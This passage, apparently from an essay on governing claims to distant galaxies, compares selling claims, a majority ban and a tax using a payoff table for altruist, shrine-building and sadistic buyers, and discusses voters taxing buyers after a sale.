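The value of each outcome depends on who the last person is. Suppose each claim produces one unit of value if an altruist uses it, none if a shrine builder does, and 10 units of harm if a sadist does. Suppose the shared good produces half a unit per claim, because voters choose something pleasant but far from ideal. The next table leaves out the 10 claims that contented people use, which are the same in every case.

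| The last person | Sale | Majority ban | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 990 | about 0 | 540 |
| Shrine builder | 0 | about 0 | 450 |
| Sadist | −9,900 | about 0 | −450 |

The tax does better than the sale whenever a claim produces more value under the voters' plan than with the average buyer. If one buyer in ten is an altruist and the rest build shrines, the average buyer produces 0.1 units per claim, much less than the voters' 0.5. If the voters choose an empty nature reserve, which is worth nothing by this measure, the sale is better. Adding one sadist for every hundred buyers lowers the buyers' average to zero, and then any shared good with some value is better than a sale. The tax alone still leaves the sadist 90 claims, so it would have to come with a ban on cruelty.

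In Forethought's model, everyone has the same preferences and gains from the tax. Here the altruist loses, because the total falls from 990 to 540 by her standards. She can't outvote 999 people. The majority could avoid this by keeping the Milky Way and letting her have the other galaxies, and they would lose almost nothing. But they would do so only if they cared about what she wants or needed something from her.

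People who sell their claims to galaxies will still be able to vote, so they could sell first and then vote to tax the buyers. Buyers who expect this will offer less, or will hurry to launch their ships before the vote. Nobody on Earth could collect a tax on what a distant galaxy produces, so a government that wanted a share of the surplus would have to take some of the claims themselves before the ships left.
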